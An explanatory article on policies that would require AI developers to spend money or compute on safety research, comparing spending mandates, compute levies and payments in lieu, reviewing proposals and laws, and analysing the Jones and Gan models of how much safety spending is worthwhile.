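# Mandated AI safety spending and compute levies, with the option to pay instead

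## What are safety spending mandates, compute levies and payments in lieu?

A safety spending mandate is a legal duty on an AI developer to devote at least a set amount or share of its money or computing power ("compute") to safety work. A compute levy is a compulsory charge that rises with the compute a firm buys, owns or uses, and a government can spend the proceeds on safety work elsewhere. A payment in lieu is a fee that a firm can lawfully pay instead of carrying out a duty itself. Under a spending mandate with this option, a developer could pay for any required safety work it doesn't do.

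All three would most obviously apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their compute bills are large and growing fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a compute and infrastructure expense of $5.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026, four times the figure of a year earlier, in its stock-market registration statement (cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

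### What safety work includes

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts technical safety research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, the control of systems after deployment, and societal resilience, which means preparing the rest of society for failures and misuse. A developer's own safety work falls mostly under the first three. Alignment research tries to make a system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. Evaluation measures what a system can do and is inclined to do, such as how much it would help an attacker. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs and intervening when it misbehaves. Security work keeps outsiders from stealing the model or hijacking it with hidden instructions.

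These activities use money and compute in different proportions. A handful of researchers can write a specification of desired behaviour with very little compute. Other work needs much more. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) points out that some research agendas need large experiments in advance, and that some safeguards need compute for as long as the model runs, because a second system has to check the first.

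### One developer under each rule

A hypothetical developer spends $20 billion a year on owned and rented compute and already does $400 million of safety work voluntarily.

Under a 5% spending mandate, the company must do $1 billion of safety work a year, so it has to add $600 million to the $400 million it already spends. If it doesn't, it breaks the law. The company picks the projects, employs the researchers and keeps what they learn unless the law requires publication.

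Under a 5% levy, the developer owes $1 billion to a fund, and someone else chooses the projects. Its $400 million of existing work does not reduce the bill, and it remains free to cut that work. The money reaches safety research only if the statute reserves it for that purpose, which is called earmarking. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a government may otherwise spend the revenue on unrelated things. If the levy base (the quantity on which the levy is charged) is all compute, even safety experiments are charged, and another $100 million of computing for them adds $5 million to the bill.

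A mandate with a payment in lieu needs one more number, the in-lieu fee: the price of each unit of required activity that the firm does not carry out. Write R for the safety work required, S for the qualifying work done and f for the fee per dollar of shortfall. The developer then pays

f × (R − S), or nothing if S is at least R.

If R is $1 billion and S is $400 million, a fee of 50 cents produces a payment of $300 million, a fee of $1 produces $600 million, and a fee of $1.50 produces $900 million.

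### Why a credited levy is the same obligation

If the government credits safety work against the levy dollar for dollar, the developer subtracts its $400 million of qualifying work from its $1 billion liability and pays $600 million. It pays the same amount under the 5% mandate with an in-lieu fee of $1. The payments under the two rules match at every level of qualifying work, from $1 billion when the developer does none to zero when it does $1 billion or more.

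The same algebra covers other fees. A levy at rate t that gives a credit of c dollars for each dollar of safety work is equivalent to a mandate at the share t/c with an in-lieu fee of c. So a 7.5% levy with a credit of $1.50 is a 5% mandate with a fee of $1.50. A 5% levy with a credit of 50 cents is a 10% mandate with a fee of 50 cents, since the developer needs $2 billion of safety work to offset a $1 billion levy. A legislature could describe that rule either way and quote either percentage.

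The table shows the arithmetic for the imaginary developer, assuming it adds to its existing $400 million of safety work only if it has no lawful alternative.

| Rule | Own safety work | Payment to the fund | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% mandate, no payment option | $1.0bn | $0 | $1.0bn |
| 5% levy, no credit | $0.4bn | $1.0bn | $1.4bn |
| 5% mandate, in-lieu fee of $1.00 | $0.4bn | $0.6bn | $1.0bn |
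| 5% levy, credit of $1.00 | $0.4bn | $0.6bn | $1.0bn |
| 5% mandate, in-lieu fee of $1.50 | $0.4bn | $0.9bn | $1.3bn |
| 7.5% levy, credit of $1.50 | $0.4bn | $0.9bn | $1.3bn |

The two rules are equivalent only if they use the same base and the same definition of qualifying work, and send the money to the same place. The credit also must not reduce the levy below zero. If a developer does $1.2 billion of safety work and the government refunds any credit beyond the levy owed, the levy subsidizes work above the threshold, which an ordinary mandate never does.

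A developer's finances depend almost entirely on the fee and the credit rule, but whether the policy is called a levy or a mandate can still matter legally. Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster. A credited levy might be able to use that procedure when a mandate with identical effects could not.

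### Compute as a separate currency

A legislature can state a mandate in dollars or as a safety compute floor, a minimum share of the developer's computing power. The two would be interchangeable if frontier developers could buy any amount of compute at a posted price, but they cannot. According to Gan, Anthropic reports in its registration statement that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments well ahead of use, and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. It describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, model development, customers and internal use.

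When chips are scarce, chip time used for safety is unavailable for other work. Suppose a developer spent $600 million on chip time that would have brought in $900 million from customers. Using it for safety would cost the developer $900 million in lost sales, while paying an in-lieu fee of $1 for each dollar of required spending would cost $600 million. The fee looks neutral in the accounts but favours payment. Scarcity also affects the fund that receives the fee, which may have $600 million in cash but be unable to find anyone with chips to sell.

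A dollar mandate also lets the developer meet its duty with salaries, contracts or office space, some of which safety research may need. A compute floor rules that out, and it rises as the industry grows. If a developer's compute spending doubles every six months, as Anthropic's did in the year to mid-2026, a duty fixed at $1 billion falls from 5% of that spending to 1.25% within a year. A duty set as a percentage of either dollars or chips avoids this decline.

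Regulators also have a reason to prefer compute as a unit. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and the chips' output is easy to count. Data and algorithms are harder to detect, restrict and measure. A count of chips must also record who owns them and who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the capacity a developer uses from the capacity it owns, since some developers mainly rent. Even then, a total shows little about what the compute was used for. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, but the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and Anthropic says it does not plan its compute workload by workload.

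### Why a developer may spend too little

The case for making AI developers pay for safety starts with negative externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on third parties without compensation and that market prices do not reflect. For example, a testing programme might cost $100 million and prevent $300 million of expected harm, of which $60 million would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. The programme is worth its cost to society, but the developer would lose money by running it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that the incentive to prevent harm is weakest where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

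A second difficulty is that much safety knowledge is a public good: one firm's use of it leaves no less for others, and once it is released, nobody can easily stop others from using it. If a research result costs $100 million and is worth $30 million to each of five developers, they gain $150 million together, but none has reason to pay for it alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument about exploratory safety research, which has fixed upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others. It also concedes that nobody knows how much exploratory work, as opposed to incremental improvement, safety will require. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar point about security, where a company gains when its competitors tighten their practices but would rather avoid the expense of tightening its own.

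The papers companies publish give some evidence of gaps in their safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For three kinds of research, it found few or no papers and little prospect that companies would gain stronger incentives to pursue them. The count is old by the standards of the field, and companies hold some safety work back for good reasons, so it is better evidence of gaps than of how much safety research companies do in total.

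Competition can also discourage safety spending. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A requirement on every developer in a country reduces this risk, but it does not bind foreign rivals. Competition does not always lead firms to neglect safety, however. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of what it adds.

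These failures need different remedies. The textbook remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity causes. A compute levy only roughly approximates this tax, because it charges the same for an hour of dangerous training as for an hour of safety testing. A shared fund that publishes its results is better suited to a public good. In a race, a common minimum does more than a tax or a fund, provided that it applies to all the rivals who matter.

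### More safety, slower progress or revenue

A government may want more safety work, slower growth in AI capabilities, or revenue. One law can serve all three to some extent, but the best design for one is usually poor for the others.

If the aim is more safety work, the law should give full credit for it, and ideally the fund would collect very little. Slowing capability growth is a separate aim, and a levy of a few percent would barely slow it. If the imaginary developer keeps its total spending at $20 billion after a 5% levy, it can buy about $19 billion of compute, a little under 5% less than before. With compute doubling every six months, it makes up the difference in about thirteen days.

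A safety compute floor may not slow AI development either. In Gan's model, a developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers, and reaches the end of a dangerous period of development after 18 months. If the extra safety compute comes out of the customers' share, every capability arrives on its original date. If it comes out of capability research, the delay is modest. By the model's formula, moving five percentage points postpones the end of the dangerous period by about 0.6 months, and halving the research share postpones it by only 4.1 months. These dates are illustrations because the model's inputs are assumptions, including the rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute. The finding that the delay depends on where the compute comes from does not rely on the exact numbers.

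Slowing AI development does not necessarily produce any safety work. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes a deliberately paced form of development in which compute and talent move out of risky activities once automated AI research passes a risk threshold. They could move into safety research, but they could also move into wider use of existing AI, in which case the developer would have slowed down without spending more on safety.

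Raising revenue is a different goal again, served by a broad base, few credits and taxpayers who carry on much as before. Faivre and Cen note the objection that firms may treat a corrective tax as a fee and carry on, and reply that this defeats only the corrective purpose, since the tax still raises money. The conflict between raising revenue and changing behaviour is sharper under a mandate with a payment in lieu, because the fund receives nothing if every developer does all the required work. Receipts could fall because developers are doing more safety work, buying less compute or starting to report ordinary engineering as safety work, and nobody could tell which from the receipts alone.

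## What has been proposed for AI, and what does the law already require?

Most proposals for directing compute or money towards AI safety specify a percentage, but the percentages apply to different things. In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence (AI systems far more capable than people). The compute would have come from OpenAI itself and gone to one research problem rather than to safety work in general.

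The wording left the amount unclear. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, it could have met the pledge by reserving 20 for alignment throughout the four years, or by handing over five a year, for a total of 20. The pledge also covered only compute secured up to that date. If a developer's compute doubles every year, 100 units become 1,600 after four years, and 20 units are then 1.25% of the total.

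OpenAI disbanded the team that was meant to use this compute in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. The pledge was voluntary, so people outside the company could do little to enforce it.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different base, calling for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. A third of an R&D budget is much less than a third of all compute, since developers also use compute to serve customers. A developer can also reach the ratio without doing any more safety work. Suppose it spends $1 billion on safety research and $11 billion on capability research. It could move $3 billion from capability to safety, or it could cut capability research to $2 billion and use the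 other $9 billion to serve customers. Both satisfy the rule, but the second slows capability research without increasing safety research.

### The AI Futures Project's two floors

In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a much more detailed plan. The group was responding to an open letter in which employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. It spent less than a week on the plan and describes its proposals as tentative.

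The plan would require each frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and, eventually, at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. A developer with a $20 billion compute bill would then spend at least $14 billion serving customers, at least $5 billion on safety and at most $1 billion on making its models more capable.

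The 70% floor closes a gap that a safety compute floor leaves open. Under a safety floor alone, a developer could take the extra compute from customers and continue its capability research as before. Under both floors, most of the compute has to come out of research. Anthropic's registration statement gives a sense of how large the change would be: according to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. (Free users are extra, so the share going to all outside users was higher.)

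A developer could get around the customer floor by serving a friendly outside company that uses the models to generate training data, then buying the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outside, and from training on customer data or any other data retained from serving customers. If customers don't want all the compute reserved for them, the developer must cut its prices until they do, or leave chips idle.

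The group would phase in the safety floor, starting at about 5%, which is low enough that little harm would follow if developers in effect used all of it for capabilities. Officials would then adjust the publication rules until the compute was producing safety progress without much capability progress, before raising the floor to around 25%. The group suggests starting a pilot immediately, with a minimum of between 5% and 20%.

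The group is less sure when the full restrictions should start. It is confident they would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, and its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think aggressive pacing would already be clearly good in expectation, while others expect it to make little difference or help only slightly.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the delay. If its developer's capability share falls from half to 5% at the start, the dangerous period lengthens from 18 months to about 33, a delay of about 15 months. The AI Futures Project assumes, however, that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. With that spillover, the delay shrinks to about ten months. The group guesses that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the American industry stopped altogether,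 so a modest change in the assumed spillover could determine whether the delay exceeds the American lead.

### Donating compute as a payment in lieu

A developer could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. This is an in-kind payment in lieu, and each donated unit would replace one unit of safety compute that the developer would otherwise have to use itself.

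When chips are scarce, paying a cash fee can be cheaper for a developer than using its chips for the research. Paying in compute removes this discount, because a donation uses as much chip time as the research would. The nonprofit also receives compute that it might have been unable to buy with the cash.

The developer still has reasons to prefer one route over the other. If it does the research itself, it chooses the questions and its staff learn from the work, but it must employ the researchers and publish their results. The AI Futures Project would let it withhold some code, such as any that reveals a model's architecture. Even so, researchers may avoid the company's best production methods in experiments they must publish, which would make the work less relevant to the systems that matter. If the developer donates instead, it avoids paying salaries and keeps its code private, but the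 nonprofits may lack access to its strongest models, which compute alone does not provide.

Much would depend on the details of the statute. A developer could choose a nonprofit that is unlikely to criticize it. It could also donate time on its oldest chips, or when demand is low, unless the rule adjusts for the quality of the compute. Nonprofits would need enough engineers to use what they receive. For the developer with a $20 billion bill, a 25% floor could mean a donation worth $5 billion a year.

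The group considers independent auditing a serious alternative to publication for enforcing the whole safety floor. Auditors would confirm that the developer used the compute for safety and estimate how much the company gained from any capability insights along the way. Regulators would then adjust the floor according to those gains. This would keep more of the research private, but auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which the publication rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

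### Rewards for leaving risky research

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, favours incentives over fixed shares. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. Once developers cross it, the government would use incentives to move compute and talent into safety work or wider use of existing AI.

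An incentive like this imposes no burden until a developer crosses the threshold, whereas a safety compute floor applies as soon as it takes effect. That fits the institute's view of the evidence, since Fist and colleagues find some empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research but consider its risks poorly understood. They also want early policies to remain useful if the risks prove small, and to avoid disadvantaging more cautious companies.

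Taxpayers would pay for a subsidy, while relief from a charge on risky research would be paid for by the developers that continued that research. A subsidy would also give developers a reason to start risky work, since those that never did would have none to move away from and so would earn no reward.

None of the institute's 23 near-term recommendations is a levy or a minimum share of spending, but several would spend public money. Fist and colleagues ask Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that works with developers on testing and standards, at least $84 million a year. They also want government research agencies to fund ways of verifying how AI hardware is used, and philanthropists to fund prize competitions on the same subject. Developers would contribute mainly information and cooperation, while taxpayers would pay most of the visible cost.

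Gan describes a different proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to use the time gained from slower development for safety research. This would delay developers without requiring them to commit a set amount of money or compute.

### The AI taxes of 2026

Tax proposals have a separate history and mostly different aims. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes that American governments have enacted or considered, or could adopt. Ten are taxes on data centres, two on chips and other computer equipment, three on data, and ten on AI companies or their products. Four would discourage employers from replacing workers, and five are general tax reforms that are relevant to AI.

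The catalogue includes several taxes that could work somewhat like a compute levy. A chip tariff and taxes on computer equipment, data centres' electricity and cloud computing would all tend to cost a developer more as it used more compute. So would a token tax, which charges for the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes, although it would fall more on the model's use than on its training.

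The purposes are different, however. Ramzanali wants taxes to raise revenue, make companies pay their fair share, cover the costs that data centres impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check concentrated power. Another aim is public ownership, which would give the public a stake in the companies' profits. AI safety research is not among these aims.

Ramzanali's explanation of the fiscal problem shows why AI tax proposals put jobs first. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so the government loses money if AI moves income from wages to profits. Helping workers also polls well. In one poll he cites, commissioned by a group campaigning for working families, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and spending the proceeds on support for workers. The group may have worded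 its questions to favour its cause, but a legislator who needs votes for an AI tax would probably still promise help for workers before grants for alignment research.

Some economists are exceptions. The growth theorist Charles Jones, for example, has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should pay for safety research.

A compute levy could raise enough money that finance ministries would want it for purposes other than AI safety. Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of compute over the next decade and cannot cancel most of the contracts, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A 5% levy on those payments would raise nearly $24 billion from one developer. Anthropic's registration statement lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO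 filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

American tax law often makes compute cheaper. Ramzanali points to sales tax exemptions, property tax reductions and accelerated write-offs for equipment. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profits and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Their profitable suppliers and partners, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. These subsidies matter for the design of a levy because they can exceed it. If a state exempts servers from a 6% sales tax and then imposes a 5% compute levy on them, a developer still pays less tax on them than an ordinary buyer would.

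### What the law requires

AI safety laws so far require developers to do certain safety work but let them decide how much money and compute to devote to it. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, must test those models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

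Both laws require some safety work, but neither sets how much a developer must spend on it. A regulator can demand more tests as models become more capable, but the requirement does not rise automatically with a developer's compute bill, as a required percentage of that bill would. One advantage of requiring the work itself is that a developer gets no credit for spending a large sum on poor tests.

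A fine under these laws is not a payment in lieu either, because a payment in lieu would leave the developer owing nothing more. A developer that skips a required test and pays the fine has still broken the law, and the regulator can continue to demand the test.

The main recent federal step was voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitoring the capabilities and alignment of their models. Internal teams are to make sure the controls work, independent auditors are to assess them, and a committee of each company's board is to oversee the results. Gan notes that the Accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. It also doesn't specify whether the compute should come from customers or capability research if a company decides to do more safety research. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls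 under the Accord without learning how much of its compute goes to safety.

### How much developers spend now

Any proposed share needs a baseline, and Anthropic published one in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute used for AI R&D went to safety work during the week of 13 to 20 July. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was about 12%.

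These estimates rely on best-effort labels and cover a single week, in which one large training run or safety experiment could have shifted the result. They may also understate safety's true share. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters) that Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. A regulator that split such compute in half, or counted all of it as safety work, would get a higher figure for the same week.

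Compute also doesn't measure all of a developer's safety effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's warning that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. According to Gan, Anthropic also says in its registration statement that it has postponed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that its safety measures could keep up. Lost sales from a postponed release may cost a developer more than months of safety experiments, but the delay would earn no credit under a safety compute floor.

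Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in an early, confidential draft of its registration statement, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' reading of the draft. The company described the returns on its safety investments as unclear and said that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

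The estimates Gan collects for OpenAI cover all research without separating out safety. By these estimates, R&D made up about three-quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The 2025 estimate for Anthropic is about 60%. Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish measurements like its own, though it concedes that the industry has no standard method for making them. Without one, two developers could report the same percentage while counting quite different work. Anthropic's share may also be a poor guide to its rivals' because the company has made safety a large part of its public identity.

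The research share matters because Anthropic's 6% is a share of R&D compute, while the AI Futures Project's floor is a share of all compute. The table converts each figure to the same base. In it, the developer with a $20 billion compute bill is assumed to spend 60% of it, or $12 billion, on research, and the R&D budget is treated as all compute. The OpenAI figure uses the more generous reading of its pledge, as of when it was made.

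| Practice or proposal | Stated share | Safety compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for July 2026 | 6% of R&D compute | $0.72bn | 3.6% |
| AI Futures Project, starting floor | 5% of all compute | $1.0bn | 5% |
| Bengio and colleagues' minimum | One third of the R&D budget | $4.0bn | 20% |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% of compute secured so far | $4.0bn | 20% |
| AI Futures Project, full floor | 25% of all compute | $5.0bn | 25% |

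A developer that matched Anthropic's 6% would therefore need about 40% more safety compute to reach even the starting floor, and nearly seven times its current amount to reach the full floor. The real increase could be larger, because the AI Futures Project would count only published research or compute that the developer gives away, and Anthropic's 6% may include unpublished work.

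## How much should be required?

To choose a percentage, a legislature has to estimate how much the required work would lower the risk and what that reduction is worth. Economists have established ways of valuing a lower risk of death. But nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of AI safety research removes, so anyone using a model to recommend an amount has to assume a figure.

### What a lower risk is worth

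In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value US government agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000), but the spending protects all the years that person has left. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or almost 6% of GDP per person, which Jones rounds to 5%.

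The calculation counts only people who are already alive, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations. Jones also makes a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

On the same values, about 340 million Americans at $10 million each come to $3,400 trillion, so an extra $1 billion of safety work pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 3.4 million. Under a 5% mandate, the imaginary developer with a $20 billion compute bill had to add $600 million of safety work, which would need to lower the probability by about one in 5.7 million. That is a small reduction, but no developer can show that a given research programme would achieve it.

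### Jones's model and its simulations

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it. Jones therefore models a household that divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. In his baseline the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If society spends n years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

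0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ.

With these inputs, Jones calculates that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the figure to 29.5%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure falls to 5.9%.

Since most of the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. Each drew the risk from a range of 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly because the risk was low and spending would have done little to reduce it.

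The best rate depends heavily on how effective spending is assumed to be. If spending a year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best rate falls from 15.8% of GDP to 7.2%. By Jones's formula, it reaches zero if the share removed drops to about 15%. A small change in a number that nobody has measured could therefore change the recommendation from a very large programme to none. More effective spending can also lower the best rate, to 12.5% if the share removed is 80%, because less money is needed.

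The recommended rates also look too high for the values that go into them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the fall in risk reflects ten years of spending, but the cost reflects only one year of lost consumption. If the cost also covered ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline would buy less than 50 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if spending equal to a year's GDP removed about 80% of the removable risk. The correction would also raise the share of simulations in which the best amount is zero to more than a third.

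The $100,000 calculation and the one-in-3.4-million test still hold after this correction, but the case for spending whole percentages of GDP is much weaker. Either way, a legislature can't use the model to choose between a 5% and a 25% mandate. A 25% mandate would require $5 billion a year from the imaginary developer, less than 0.02% of American GDP, and the first few billion dollars may be far more productive than the average dollar in a programme costing trillions.

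In slides from July 2025, Jones says the missing part of the argument is how effective the spending is. He raises the GPU tax only as a closing question and doesn't propose a rate or test the idea in his model.

### Gan's model of a single developer

Gan starts with a developer that spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. His regulator changes these shares to make a permanent loss of human control over AI as unlikely as possible during the 18-month dangerous period. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received in that period, and no capability may arrive more than twelve months late.

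Half of the danger in the model builds up with each month that the developer spends at a given level of capability, and half comes from each step to a higher level. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. The speed of learning depends on s, the share of compute in safety research:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05).

At the original 5% share, y equals 1. Doubling the share to 10% produces 21% more learning, and raising it to 25% produces 62% more. The table also shows how long each share takes to halve the later danger, based on Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is.

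| Safety share | Learning speed | Gain from the last five points | Months of research to halve later danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 0.21 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 0.13 | 5.4 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 0.12 | 5.0 |

For the developer with a $20 billion compute bill, each five-point increase costs another $1 billion a year. The increase from 20% to 25% produces a little over half as much extra learning as the increase from 5% to 10%.

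These diminishing returns come from Gan's formula, not from data. He assumes that half of the learning at the original share needs no dedicated compute, since researchers can learn from studying models already in use. He assumes square-root returns for the other half, so four times the compute doubles that half. In one variant, he replaces the square root with an exponent of 0.2, which makes returns diminish faster. Raising the share from 5% to 25% then produces only 19% more learning instead of 62%.

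### Who gives up the compute

Taking the extra safety compute from customers delays no capability, but they get less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new capability arrives. At the allocation where Gan compares the two sources, this removes about 25% more danger per unit of compute than taking it from customers. But the developer also finishes its capability research later, so customers wait longer for the compute it used for that research.

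The harm from that postponement depends on how much compute customers could use once the research is finished. Gan's threshold is 63.5% of the developer's compute. If customers could use more than that, they have a lot to gain from an early finish, so the developer should take the safety compute from them now. If they could use less, they lose little from a delay, and the developer should take compute from capability research too.

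The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the regulator lets customers lose about 30% of their service instead of 11.5%, capability research becomes the cheaper source even when customers could use all the compute it frees. The same happens if the developer starts with more than 64% of its compute in capability research. The threshold also ranges from 43% to 240% depending on how quickly extra service is assumed to lose its value to customers. Above 100%, capability research is always the cheaper source.

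Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, because at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. But that 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share spent on research could be below 64%.

### Why the model favours early safety work

If the developer holds its safety share constant and takes the compute from customers, the 11.5% limit on lost service allows a share of 14.8%. This lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The developer can lower it further, for the same loss of service, by concentrating the safety work early. In Gan's best two-stage rule, safety gets 25.8% of compute until the developer is 30% of the way through the period's capability gains, then 5% for the rest, which lowers the probability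 to 52%. With twelve stages, safety starts with more than a third of compute and drops to 5% by the halfway point in capability, and the probability falls to 51%.

Early safety work reduces all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less, since the models they give up are weaker and the developer has fewer chips. The early period is long, however, because AI speeds up the research as it improves. The developer needs about 12 of the 18 months to make the first 30% of the capability gains.

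The most obvious objection is that researchers may learn little about dangerous systems until those systems exist. Gan allows for this, but his model could favour later work only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. His baseline also assumes that knowledge from weaker models applies fully to stronger ones, and that learning depends on the safety share rather than the number of chips. If learning rose with the square root of the chips devoted to it, the growth of compute would no longer favour early work, but early work would still have the advantage of protecting later months.

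### What the probabilities rest on

As Gan says, his inputs are assumed judgments, not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judges that careful regulation could reduce it to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the effect of a twelve-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. He chose the starting shares and the limit on lost service himself.

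He also runs the model from a starting probability of 25%, which the best twelve-stage rule lowers to 14%. This is the same effect as the fall from 75% to 51%, because in both cases the rule removes a little under half of the danger accumulated over the period. The results are therefore not evidence about which starting probability is right.

The productivity of safety research matters much more to the result. If productivity is a quarter of Gan's baseline and the underlying dangers are unchanged, the starting probability becomes 97.9%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 96.8%. If productivity is one and a half times the baseline, the same share lowers the probability from 51% to 31%. Jones's answer also depends on the productivity of safety research, which is unknown.

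A legislature also can't use the 14.8% share to decide how much to require, because that share follows from the 11.5% limit on lost service. If customers may lose 34.5% of their service, the constant safety share rises to about 31% and the probability of catastrophe falls to 41%. If they may lose 69.1%, the share rises to about 46% and the probability falls to 31%. Each extra percentage point of compute spent on safety lowers the risk by less than the one before, but the model can't be used to identify where to stop because it includes no price for customers' service or value for a life.

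### How quickly can safety research grow?

In both models, research can expand as fast as its budget. The developer in Gan's model can move more than a third of its compute into safety on the first day and use it as productively as his formula allows. In practice, expanding research also requires people who know how to use the money.

Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay only slightly increases the number of scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used survey data on the pay of scientific staff and found that US government research spending raised wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was tied to defence. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise.

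A mandate can raise researchers' pay more than it increases the amount of research. Suppose the safety field employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each, and a mandate raises spending from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. If nobody new can do the work, pay rises to $1.5 million and the extra $500 million buys no additional research. If the number of researchers rises to 1,200 and pay rises to $1.25 million, the country gets 20% more researchers for 50% more money. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how effective research policy is may be 30% to 50% too high because they ignore the rise in researchers' wages.

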